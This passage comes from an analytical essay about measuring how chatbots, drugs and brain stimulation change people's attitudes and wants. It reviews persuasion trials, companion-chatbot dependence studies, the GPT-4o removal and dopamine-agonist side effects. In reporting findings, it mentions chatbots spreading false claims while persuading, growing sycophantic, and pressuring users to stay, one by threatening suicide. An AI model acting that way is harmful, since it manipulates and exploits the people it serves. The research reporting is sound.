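| **Later measurement** | Minutes later, with a new dilemma and new questions | Two weeks later, with the same scenes and questions |
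| **Shift by then** | Near zero | Still present, but of uncertain size |

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes (d) of 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness, rising to 1.04 and 2.27 after two weeks, and conclude that the effect grew stronger. These figures appear to be a mistake. With the 26 people analysed, a d of 1.58 would have a probability far below one in a million of arising by chance, but the published probability is 0.001. All four published probabilities fit closely if the figures labelled d are the standard deviations of people's changes. Dividing the average changes by these standard deviations gives effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.79 right after the conversation, and 0.51 and 0.65 two weeks later. These are still substantial effects for a five-minute chat, but they did not grow. The average ratings did move a little further during the two weeks, though not by a statistically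 significant amount.

Another problem is regression to the mean. People who happen to give an unusually high rating today will probably give a lower one next time, even if their opinion hasn't changed. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so chance alone would make it look persuasive. The researchers checked for this by separately tracking high and low ratings of scenes the chatbot had not discussed. Neither changed significantly over the five minutes, which is good evidence that the immediate effect was real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed scenes fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so the chatbot's effect relative to the undiscussed scenes shrank.

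Despite the paper's title, its participants showed an attitude shift. The two results may both be right, because someone can become more lenient about the manager and still care about fairness as much as before. Rahman and colleagues changed the dilemma before measuring again, so they could not see whether people still thought differently about the dilemma they had discussed. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenes each time, so they could not see whether the change carried over to anything else, and people may have remembered their earlier answers. The effect was narrow even within those scenes, since the push toward leniency did not significantly change how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved.

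### Larger trials of persuasion

Much larger trials give better estimates of how far a chatbot can move attitudes and how quickly the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with the position was 9.4 points higher than in a control group. The researchers estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. When they questioned some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

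*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds a human baseline and a longer follow-up. Debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition shifted people's views by 8.3 points in conversations that typically lasted about 15 minutes. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

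If the effect had kept fading at the 2025 trial's rate of about 60 percent a month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears early while a small part stays. An operator therefore can't work out the lasting effect from the first month's results.

The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. A good debater would trigger a tripwire set at 8 points per conversation, though nobody proposes to pause human debate. If the debater is the baseline, the AI exceeds it by only 4.6 points, and an operator could remove that excess by slowing the chatbot down. When the researchers restricted the AI to short messages at a debater's writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It still moved people by nearly 10 points, so the operator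 would satisfy the rule and keep most of the chatbot's influence.

### Opinion on same-sex marriage

Attitudes can also change quickly without any chatbot. According to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*, 27 percent of Americans told Gallup in 1996 that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. By 2022 the figure was 71 percent, a rise of about 1.7 points a year. Many people see this change as moral progress.

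In terms of Cohen's d, the average moved by roughly 1.2 standard deviations in 26 years, or less than 0.5 per decade, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve and people answer "yes" when their support is above a certain level. A chatbot moved the participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment about as far in 15 minutes as the average moved in a decade, but they had moved back before the session ended, so the two shifts are not equivalent. Short intervals produce the highest speeds because they include passing moods. A speed limit therefore means little unless the rule also fixes the time between measurements, which for attitudes should probably be months.

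Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2022, after a long rise. ZENIT's *Here's what the new 2026 Gallup study says about the decline* (2026) puts national support at 65 percent and reports that most of the fall occurred among Republicans. Their support dropped from 55 percent to 37 percent in four years, or 4.5 points a year. A limit of 3 points a year would have allowed the national rise, at its average pace, but the Republican decline would have triggered it. That result, which supporters of same-sex marriage might welcome, would depend only on where the limit happened to be set. If opinion had risen quickly and fallen slowly, the same limit would have allowed the decline instead.

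Each side can also describe the change it favors as learning. Supporters might say that people got to know gay couples and dropped a prejudice. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* quotes Tony Perkins, president of the conservative Family Research Council, who says that Americans were assured nothing else would change, and that what followed explains the falling support. Measuring the speed more precisely cannot settle this dispute.

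The imprecision of polls would also delay a warning. Gallup's 2026 poll of 1,001 adults had a sampling error of 4 points either way, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*. The error on the difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points, so at 1.7 points a year, opinion would have to move for more than three years before two polls could reliably detect the change. Switching pollsters would make the comparison even less reliable. An Economist/YouGov poll from July 2026, which Christian Today also reports, found only 54 percent support, with 13 percent unsure. That figure differs from Gallup's 65 percent by more than six years of change at the historical rate. And as with the contraceptive pill, polls alone measure the total speed of change, not the part that a product caused.

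### Learning and manipulation at the same speed

Someone who learns that a belief was false may change her mind in a minute, and so may someone who falls for a lie. The persuasion trials suggest that the two are hard for an observer to tell apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims. However, only 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

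The recipients could not tell true claims from false ones either. In the trial with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the other party had lied or made things up. Their sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A survey that asked users whether a chatbot had taught them something would therefore fail to separate those who had learned something true from those who had been misinformed.

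An operator could also check whether a chatbot's claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system rate more than 466,000 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A fast shift combined with many false claims is a much better reason for a pause than a fast shift alone. But an accuracy check would not catch a chatbot that gives a one-sided impression using only true claims. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots advocated nothing, and people's priorities still moved, perhaps because of which considerations the chatbots emphasized.

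Speed alone is therefore a reason to look more closely at a product, and a poor reason to pause it.

### Awareness, direction and persistence

A product that changes users' minds without their noticing might seem manipulative. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets, and the researchers infer that people were unaware of the influence. But the paper does not report asking them whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and people can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, seven ratings of the chatbot together explained only 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people's views moved, and even that could be due to chance. With 150 chatbot users, the experiment could have missed a modest link between the ratings and attitude change.

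People's unawareness of an influence would be a poor sign that it is harmful, because they pick up many of their views from friends and family without noticing. Being aware of an influence also offers limited protection. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

Who chose the direction of an attitude change is more informative than how fast it happened. Teng and colleagues' chatbot chose whether to argue for leniency or strictness based only on the participant's rating, before they had discussed the scene. It was supposed to raise ratings by bringing up points such as foreseeable harm, and lower them by bringing up points such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. A good ethics teacher might mention all of these points, but she would choose them because they fit the case.

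An auditor could test for this by instructing the chatbot to push some users toward one view of a scene and others toward the opposite view, assigning users at random. If users moved in whichever direction the chatbot was told to push, their new views would reflect the operator's choice more than the merits of the case. The auditor would have to measure each user's movement in that direction, because opposite shifts would partly cancel out if all users' changes were simply averaged.

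This test would miss the shift toward personal focus, since nobody had told the three chatbots to cause it. It would also flag some welcome persuasion. In the trial with professional fundraisers, people gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus when persuaded by an AI system than when persuaded by the fundraisers. The operator had chosen the direction there too, but few people would object to such a chatbot if it was open about what it was doing. Hiding the direction is more worrying than choosing one, and an auditor can check the operator's instructions for a hidden direction without measuring any user.

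The indicator would improve most if it counted only shifts still present after several months. This would exclude passing moods, and the change that Rahman and colleagues found would not have triggered it. It would not separate learning from manipulation, because knowledge lasts too. Rahman and colleagues mention research in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which was a welcome change. But it would at least limit the indicator to changes large enough to matter later.

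A warning based on the speed of attitude change could still miss temporary shifts that recur. For example, a man might ask a chatbot for advice before every important decision, and each conversation might make him care a little more about his own success for the next half hour. A survey between conversations would find no change, yet he would make all his important decisions with altered priorities. To catch this, researchers would have to measure some users right after a conversation and others much later, and report the two results separately.

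Waiting also makes the remaining effect harder to measure. In the ten-month follow-up, the AI's estimated effect was 1.9 points, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, even with 2,782 people. With a tripwire set at a lasting shift of 2 points, the researchers could not have said whether the AI had crossed it.

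## Can dependence be detected before it is widespread?

A companion app can change what its users want without changing their opinions, because they may come to want the app itself. A survey of attitudes would miss this. People are dependent on a technology when they keep seeking it out, or seek it out more, even as they enjoy it or benefit from it less, or when they are distressed if someone takes it away.

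Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want what they don't enjoy, as when someone keeps scrolling through videos that bore him. Wanting can far exceed liking in addiction, and also in the compulsive gambling that some drugs for Parkinson's disease can set off. A company that tracks only how often people come back can't detect this gap, because wanting is enough to bring them back.

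### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot can make wanting and liking diverge. They added a set of numbers to one language model's internal calculations at five strengths, from −1 to +1. At +1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself as a friend might. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

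The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population, and randomly assigned each to one version of the chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about government policy. Half of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

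On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had become a little bored with the warm chatbots and fonder of the cold ones.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Users of warm chatbots also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single session had no clear effect on this a month later.

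Warmth brought no detectable psychological benefit over the month. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and contact with friends and family. Users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on the combined score for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05. People who discussed emotional matters ended up slightly worse off than those who debated policy.

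The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking because it rests largely on one question. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. The researchers paid participants, and 93 percent said they enjoyed the study, so some may have been sad that the study was over. A less subjective measure also suggests wanting. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. But people also say goodbye out of politeness, and the researchers had not randomly assigned participants to one session or a month.

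Part of the effect may come from flattery, because turning up the warmth also made the model more sycophantic.

### From 23 people to a million

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose wanting and liking had diverged. They estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress, the measure of wanting, rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45 percent of people and both fell in 18 percent. Another 14 percent liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

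They then calculated the "number needed to harm", a figure that epidemiologists use to say how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the comparison group)

The number was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones. Together with the published odds ratio, this implies that roughly 21 percent of people had the profile with cold versions and roughly 25 percent with warm ones. The number was 11 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither.

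Dividing a million users by 23 gives about 43,000 extra cases, and dividing by 11 gives about 91,000. Numbers like these are fragile, but they could easily end up in a regulator's threshold.

The estimate is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase, and their result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.025). A conventional two-sided confidence interval calculated from that p-value would run from about zero to about 87,000 cases per million. The comparison group also used a deliberately cold chatbot, which people who give up a companion app probably wouldn't switch to, and the trial had no group that went the month without any AI sessions.

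A bigger problem is that the profile depends only on the direction of the two trends, so it includes someone whose distress rose and whose liking fell by just one point each. Distress rose in about 68 percent of participants and liking fell in about 41 percent. If the two trends were independent, about 28 percent of people would show both by chance, which is more than the 23 percent who did. We may therefore learn little about any one person from the profile, but the difference between the warm and cold versions is still informative because the researchers assigned participants to them at random.

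OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1,500 per million, show signs of heightened attachment. This differs so much from the other figure mainly because the two count different things. A tripwire based on "dependent users" could produce either figure if it doesn't specify the test.

### Heavy users and everyone else

In an earlier trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

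Average emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to continue beyond the five minutes, so dependence may have caused the longer use. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it also can't show whether ChatGPT made people in general more dependent.

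A person who scored a point higher than someone else after the first week scored about three quarters of a point higher at the end. An operator might therefore find many of the people at risk within days, although some of the stability in scores probably reflects people's personalities more than the chatbot's influence.

The same trial shows how an indicator of dependence could miss a change in what people want. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after freely chosen ones. Yet Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that personal conversations produced the largest shift in whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. The preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent, while the preferences of people who had discussed non-personal topics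 hardly changed. These are stated preferences, and participants may not have acted on them. Still, a tripwire based on the dependence scale would have pointed to a different group from the one whose preferences shifted most.

Developers can study far more people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT had a language model answer 25 questions about more than 3 million conversations, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs of emotional engagement. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, and the heaviest users of voice conversations reported slightly more distress at changes to the model's voice or personality.

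Harm this concentrated will barely change the average. If 1 percent of users rise by two points on the five-point dependence scale and nobody else changes, the average rises by 0.02. The operator should instead report the share of users above some high score, but detecting changes in rare cases requires large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 21 to 25 percent, researchers need about 1,700 people in each group. For a rise from 0.15 to 0.3 percent, they need about 16,000 in each group. Few university teams can afford a study that large, but a large operator could do it in an afternoon.

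### People who call themselves dependent

Another weakness of questionnaires is that many people who consider themselves dependent disagree with the statements on them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but this group's typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was on the "disagree" side, and their typical answer about being unable to bear losing access was the lowest on the scale.

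Part of the explanation is that they meant something else by the word. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The others described turning to a chatbot first for every question, handing over decisions and schoolwork, and losing skills. A programmer said their coding ability had begun to atrophy. The questions on scales adapted from work on addiction or unhappy relationships are mainly about distress and craving.

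The scales still have some use, since answers to the significant items on dependence correlated with people's own sense of being dependent, at between 0.39 and 0.50. They seem to put people in roughly the right order, but an operator who counted only those who "agree" would find almost nobody. People's own descriptions aren't a perfect standard either, since some may say they are dependent on a chatbot the way others say they are dependent on coffee.

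Newer questionnaires start from what users say. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users in China, 33 of whom described negative reactions when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. The researchers turned the interviews into a 20-item scale, with separation anxiety as one of its four parts, and tested it on 673 people. The scale is probably better at measuring attachment to a companion, but it would not identify a student who can no longer start an essay alone. An operator needs to decide which kind of dependence it is trying to prevent before choosing the questions.

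### Four ways to measure dependence

Time spent is the easiest measure to collect because every operator already records it. However, the young adults who called themselves dependent differed from the rest in how often they used a chatbot, not in how long each session lasted. Milton and colleagues point out that laws on companion chatbots tend to treat long sessions as the warning sign. The difference in frequency is consistent with the ChatGPT trial, in which total daily time was associated with dependence, because many short sessions can add up to a lot of time. Neither frequency nor total time can distinguish a dependent user from one who is working to a deadline.

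Classifiers can examine what people write without waiting for survey answers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI. At least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the companion on important decisions, appeared in 63.2 percent of the histories, and visible harm appeared in 10.5 percent. So at most one in six of the histories flagged for such a behaviour also contained visible harm.

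Freely available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one setup. Because isolated signs are common, Nguyen and colleagues want operators to respond in steps to recurring combinations of behaviours. No one yet knows whether classifiers can give an early warning. Half of the donors whose data included usable dates had histories covering a few hours or less, which is too short to watch dependence develop. Classifiers also cannot detect harm that users never mention to the chatbot, however long the history.

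A planned withdrawal would test dependence more directly. Suppose the operator of the companion app recruits 2,000 volunteers and asks a random half to stop using it for a week. Researchers could compare the two groups' distress and sleep, ask whether those who stopped saw friends or just opened another app, and check whether they enjoy the companion when they return. Some people might be better off without it, as in the trial where people who lost access to Facebook reported greater well-being. No such experiment on companion apps appears to have been published.

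The most dependent users would be the least likely to volunteer, and the researchers would need to let anyone in serious distress go back early. The app would also have to stay neutral. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions coaxed users to keep talking, and one threatened suicide when a user suggested ending the relationship. If people fail to leave such an app, the reason may be pressure as much as a change in their own motives. (The pressure would be a good reason to act against the operator without measuring dependence at all.)

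| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Time spent** | Covers every user from the first day | Confuses useful or enjoyable use with dependence |
| **Questionnaires** | Can ask about liking and wanting separately | Depend on the wording, the cut-off and who answers |
| **Conversation classifiers** | Can follow many users without asking them anything | Flag many people without visible harm, and require access to private conversations |
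| **Planned withdrawal** | Shows what happens when people stop | Misses those who refuse to stop, and may distress those who agree |

The inexpensive measures could help an operator decide where to look. Questionnaires, and then a small withdrawal study, could check what the signs mean. Under China's rules, providers are already expected to recognise excessive dependence in individual users, but a population-wide tripwire would also need these follow-up checks.

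### The removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran something like a withdrawal test. When it introduced GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored access for paying users within days. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user: "I cried all morning. Please let us choose the earlier model again."

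*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Some posts did both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

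These percentages can't be used to estimate how common dependence was among ChatGPT's users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. People also write dramatically when they want a company to reverse a decision. Users had lost one model but could still use other chatbots, so someone who depended on chatbots in general might not have complained.

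Lai's analysis also suggests that much of the anger was about losing a choice. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to include demands for rights and a say in decisions. A person can resent losing a favourite tool without being dependent on it. The episode is good evidence that some users were strongly attached, but it came too late to serve as a warning, and nobody can use it to estimate how common such attachment was.

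### Pausing without cutting people off

A pause that cuts off existing users can cause the distress that the rule is meant to limit. Nguyen and colleagues describe reports of grief, anxiety and sleep problems when the companion app Soulmate closed. Lai mentions that some Soulmate users tried to recreate their companions on other services, so shutting one app may also send its most attached users to a competitor with fewer safeguards.

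Stopping new enrolment avoids this and still keeps the number of people at risk from growing. It doesn't help people who are already dependent, and they may need a gradual reduction with notice and support (a taper). An operator could first cut back the features that encourage attachment, such as messages urging a user to come back, and reduce ordinary conversation later.

Even small changes can hurt if they are abrupt. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt that their companion had died. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o protests, found that users discussed notice periods, the pace of removal and whether a replacement was ready. OpenAI later announced in early 2026 that outside developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). That gave them a few weeks' notice at most, which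 may be enough time to rewrite software but is short for ending what a user regards as a friendship.

Another possible taper is to make a chatbot gradually colder. In Kirk and colleagues' results, attachment was highest at a strength of +0.5 and lower at +1, so toning down an extremely effusive companion could make its users more attached before it made them less so. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, below the peak, so making it colder should reduce attachment. Both predictions assume that changing one person's chatbot has the same effect as giving different people different chatbots, which nobody seems to have tested. No trial appears to have compared a taper with a sudden stop.

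Advance notice would probably bring some of the distress forward, as in the final week of the British trial. If the operator announces a taper and then keeps asking users how sad they would be to lose the app, the announcement may raise the distress they report. Distress caused by the pause could then keep the release condition from being met and prolong the pause. Measuring distress in a comparison group that keeps full access, or waiting until users have settled into the new arrangement, would give a fairer measure.

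## What brain implants and drugs have shown about changed motives

For decades, doctors have been changing what some patients want, mostly by accident. The best-documented cases come from Parkinson's disease, because its treatments act on dopamine, a chemical the brain uses both to control movement and to drive wanting. Researchers didn't study these cases to test tripwires, but the cases show how long doctors can take to notice a change in motives, even in patients they see regularly.

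### A drug for stiffness that causes gambling

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply dopamine to the circuits controlling movement. Drugs called dopamine agonists stimulate the dopamine receptors directly. A tablet can't target one circuit, so the drug also reaches the mesolimbic pathways, which are involved in reward. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) reports that researchers have linked this to pathological gambling, hypersexuality, impulsive shopping and binge eating. Doctors call these impulse control disorders when a person cannot resist an urge that harms her or somebody else.

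The largest study compared patients who were taking an agonist with patients who were not. Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues assessed 3,090 people with Parkinson's, and MDedge reported these figures from a conference:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
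| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

The agonist may not have caused the whole difference, because doctors chose who got one and younger patients are at higher risk anyway. If it did, one in ten patients taking it would have a disorder because of it.

Those figures describe a single moment, but *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) reports on 411 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among patients without a disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of those who had never taken one. The 12.4 percent figure is very uncertain (margin of error 4.8 to 30 percent) because nearly everyone in the study took an agonist at some point.

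There is strong evidence that the drugs change what people want, although some neurologists at first thought the disease was responsible. Corvol found that the risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. People without Parkinson's develop them too. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome, an irresistible urge to move, and between 6 and 17 percent of those patients are thought to be affected, according to the BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges*.

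### How long the warnings took

A convenient starting date is 1996, when doctors began prescribing ropinirole, one of the most widely used dopamine agonists, according to its maker, GSK, as reported by Medical Brief. Most of the early dates below come from *Dopamine agonists*, a report by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA.

| Date | Step | Years since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | First journal articles on gambling in treated patients | 4 |
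| 2003 | One clinic finds nine gamblers in its records; a GSK report links ropinirole to "deviant" sexual behaviour | 7 |
| July 2006 | European Union experts recommend a warning for all dopamine agonists | 10 |
| August 2007 | A UK bulletin tells doctors to warn patients | 11 |
| 2010 | The largest study puts the rate at about 17 percent | 14 |
| 2026 | The UK regulator agrees to correct the frequency in one drug's leaflet | 30 |

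The first published reports therefore took about four years to appear, and an official warning for the whole class took ten. The delay may have been longer, because Public Citizen's *Petition to the FDA on Dopamine Agonist Drugs* (2016) dates the first case reports suggesting a link with older agonists to the 1980s. However, the product information for pramipexole, another agonist, already mentioned gambling before the class-wide warning.

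Even then, the warning understated the risk. *Dopamine agonists* (2007), in the UK bulletin Drug Safety Update, called the compulsions "rare class effects". Nearly two decades later, Titheradge's *'He would have been horrified'* reported for BBC News that leaflets for pramipexole still listed impulse control disorders in Parkinson's as "uncommon", meaning that they affect fewer than one patient in a hundred. The same leaflets did list an "urge to behave in an unusual way" as common. Pramipexole's manufacturer had funded the study that found a rate of 17 percent. The regulator said it would correct the error, and in March 2026 it began reviewing the warnings for all eight drugs in the class.

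### Why nobody noticed sooner

Regulators relied heavily on doctors and patients to report problems on their own initiative. In November 2005 the UK asked other European countries what reports they had received. Sixteen replied, and only France, the Netherlands and the UK had received reports of gambling. The UK had six. The harm was obvious in three of those cases, where the patients had each lost between £100,000 and £300,000.

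The clinic in the table found its nine gamblers by searching the records of 1,884 patients. Public Citizen calculates that these nine were 0.7 percent of the patients taking agonists. When Weintraub's team assessed patients for gambling directly, they found a rate five times as high. The two groups came from different clinics, but the gap is about what one would expect if most gamblers never tell their neurologist. A person who starts gambling at 60 may blame boredom or weakness, and has good reasons to hide it. One woman told the BBC it took her years to connect her sexual urges with her tablets.

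A doctor who knew what to look for could have noticed much sooner, because in seven of the nine gamblers the gambling began within a month of a dose increase. The change should also have been easy to spot, since *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, a review, notes that people with Parkinson's are generally described as cautious, punctual and not inclined to seek novelty.

The risk is known, and official guidance calls for people on these treatments to have a discussion about impulsive behaviour at least once a year. Yet Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* reports that in the charity's 2025 audit, one in four had no recorded discussion in the preceding year.

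### Wants that conflict with values

A compulsion may not be a change in values. The woman who spoke to the BBC said part of her still knew that what she was doing was wrong. Another patient said, "I knew that the behaviour wasn't me, but I couldn't control it." These are extreme cases of wanting, as distinct from liking, and the patients' lasting values seem to have survived well enough for them to feel ashamed.

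Others apparently had no such insight. The American label for pramipexole tells doctors to ask specifically about new urges because patients "may not recognize these behaviors as abnormal". Such a patient might sincerely report on a survey that nothing had changed. Nobody seems to have given patients a values questionnaire before and during treatment, so it is unclear whether years of compulsive gambling change what a person thinks is worth doing.

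Stopping the drug usually helps, but not always. In one French case, a patient's heightened libido subsided after a dose reduction, but the gambling continued. Withdrawal can also cause harm. The patient leaflet for ropinirole, published by emc, lists depression, apathy and anxiety as possible effects of stopping or reducing the drug, so a pause would need a taper here too.

### Deep brain stimulation and personality

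Deep brain stimulation is closer to what a consumer implant would do, but the evidence about it is much weaker. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* describes 40 patients who filled in personality questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Their scores fell for persistence, or keeping going despite fatigue or frustration, and for self-transcendence, a scale on which low scorers are more self-centred. Their relatives reported that the patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients did not report this change in themselves.

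The study concludes that stimulation is associated with greater impulsivity. I am not convinced that its figures are strong evidence for this. The questionnaires contain more than a dozen scales, and none of the three results (p = 0.006, 0.024 and 0.027) would remain significant after the strictest usual correction for testing that many. The patients were also taking less dopamine medication after surgery. Apathy is a known effect of reducing dopamine agonists, so the change in drugs could have caused the lower persistence.

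*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* gives a better idea of how often patients and relatives disagree. The study compared two treatments. In it, 17 people with stimulators and their close relatives looked back, typically after four years, and rated how the patient had changed. Eleven patients and 14 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic (more prone to worry and low mood), while 12 patients and 13 relatives reported a fall in extraversion. These similar totals can hide disagreement within pairs. For neuroticism, anywhere from three to nine of the 17 pairs could have disagreed.

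The same study included 15 people who had no electrodes. A pump delivered levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, into their intestines. Ten of them said they had become less conscientious, as did 11 of the 17 people with stimulators. The similar rates suggest that advancing disease, dopamine treatment or aging, rather than the stimulation, could explain much of the change, although the pump group had typically been treated for only six months.

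Interview findings on personality change after deep brain stimulation are mixed. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, notes that two earlier interview studies of people with movement disorders mention no personality change, though the interviewers may not have asked about it. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a systematic review, includes an Australian study that followed 11 patients and their caregivers for nine months after surgery. These families noticed changes, especially where the disease had progressed. For some, though, stimulation restored the person they had known before the illness. Patients and caregivers seemed largely unaware before surgery that personality change was a risk.

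That last group makes it hard to choose a baseline. A man who becomes talkative and ambitious again after surgery has changed a great deal since the week before it, but he has gone back to how he was ten years earlier. A tripwire that used the week before surgery as its baseline would count his recovery as harm.

### Is it a change of identity?

In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) define personality as relatively stable patterns of emotion, behaviour, thought and desire. They review questionnaires, interviews and studies that asked patients which of their characteristics they valued, and identify the lack of randomized trials as a general limitation. Without such trials, researchers can't separate the effects of the stimulation from those of the disease, the drugs and the experience of brain surgery.

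Saying that someone's identity has changed is a larger claim than saying that their personality score has, because a person can become more impulsive and still have the same commitments, memories and loves. The evidence makes it plausible that stimulation changes motivation in some patients, and relatives are sometimes the ones who notice. But the evidence is too weak to show that stimulation commonly makes someone a different person, or to rule out that it occasionally does.

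One problem is that clinicians lack reliable tools for assessing complex personality-related changes. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, were still calling for such tools after more than 100,000 patients had received the treatment.

### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

Some healthy people take psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin hoping to change how they see the world. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the drugs do this. According to *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, they followed users over time in two studies, one online and one within a placebo-controlled clinical trial. After taking a psychedelic, people moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical. They moved toward panpsychism, the view that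 mind is present throughout nature, and toward fatalism.

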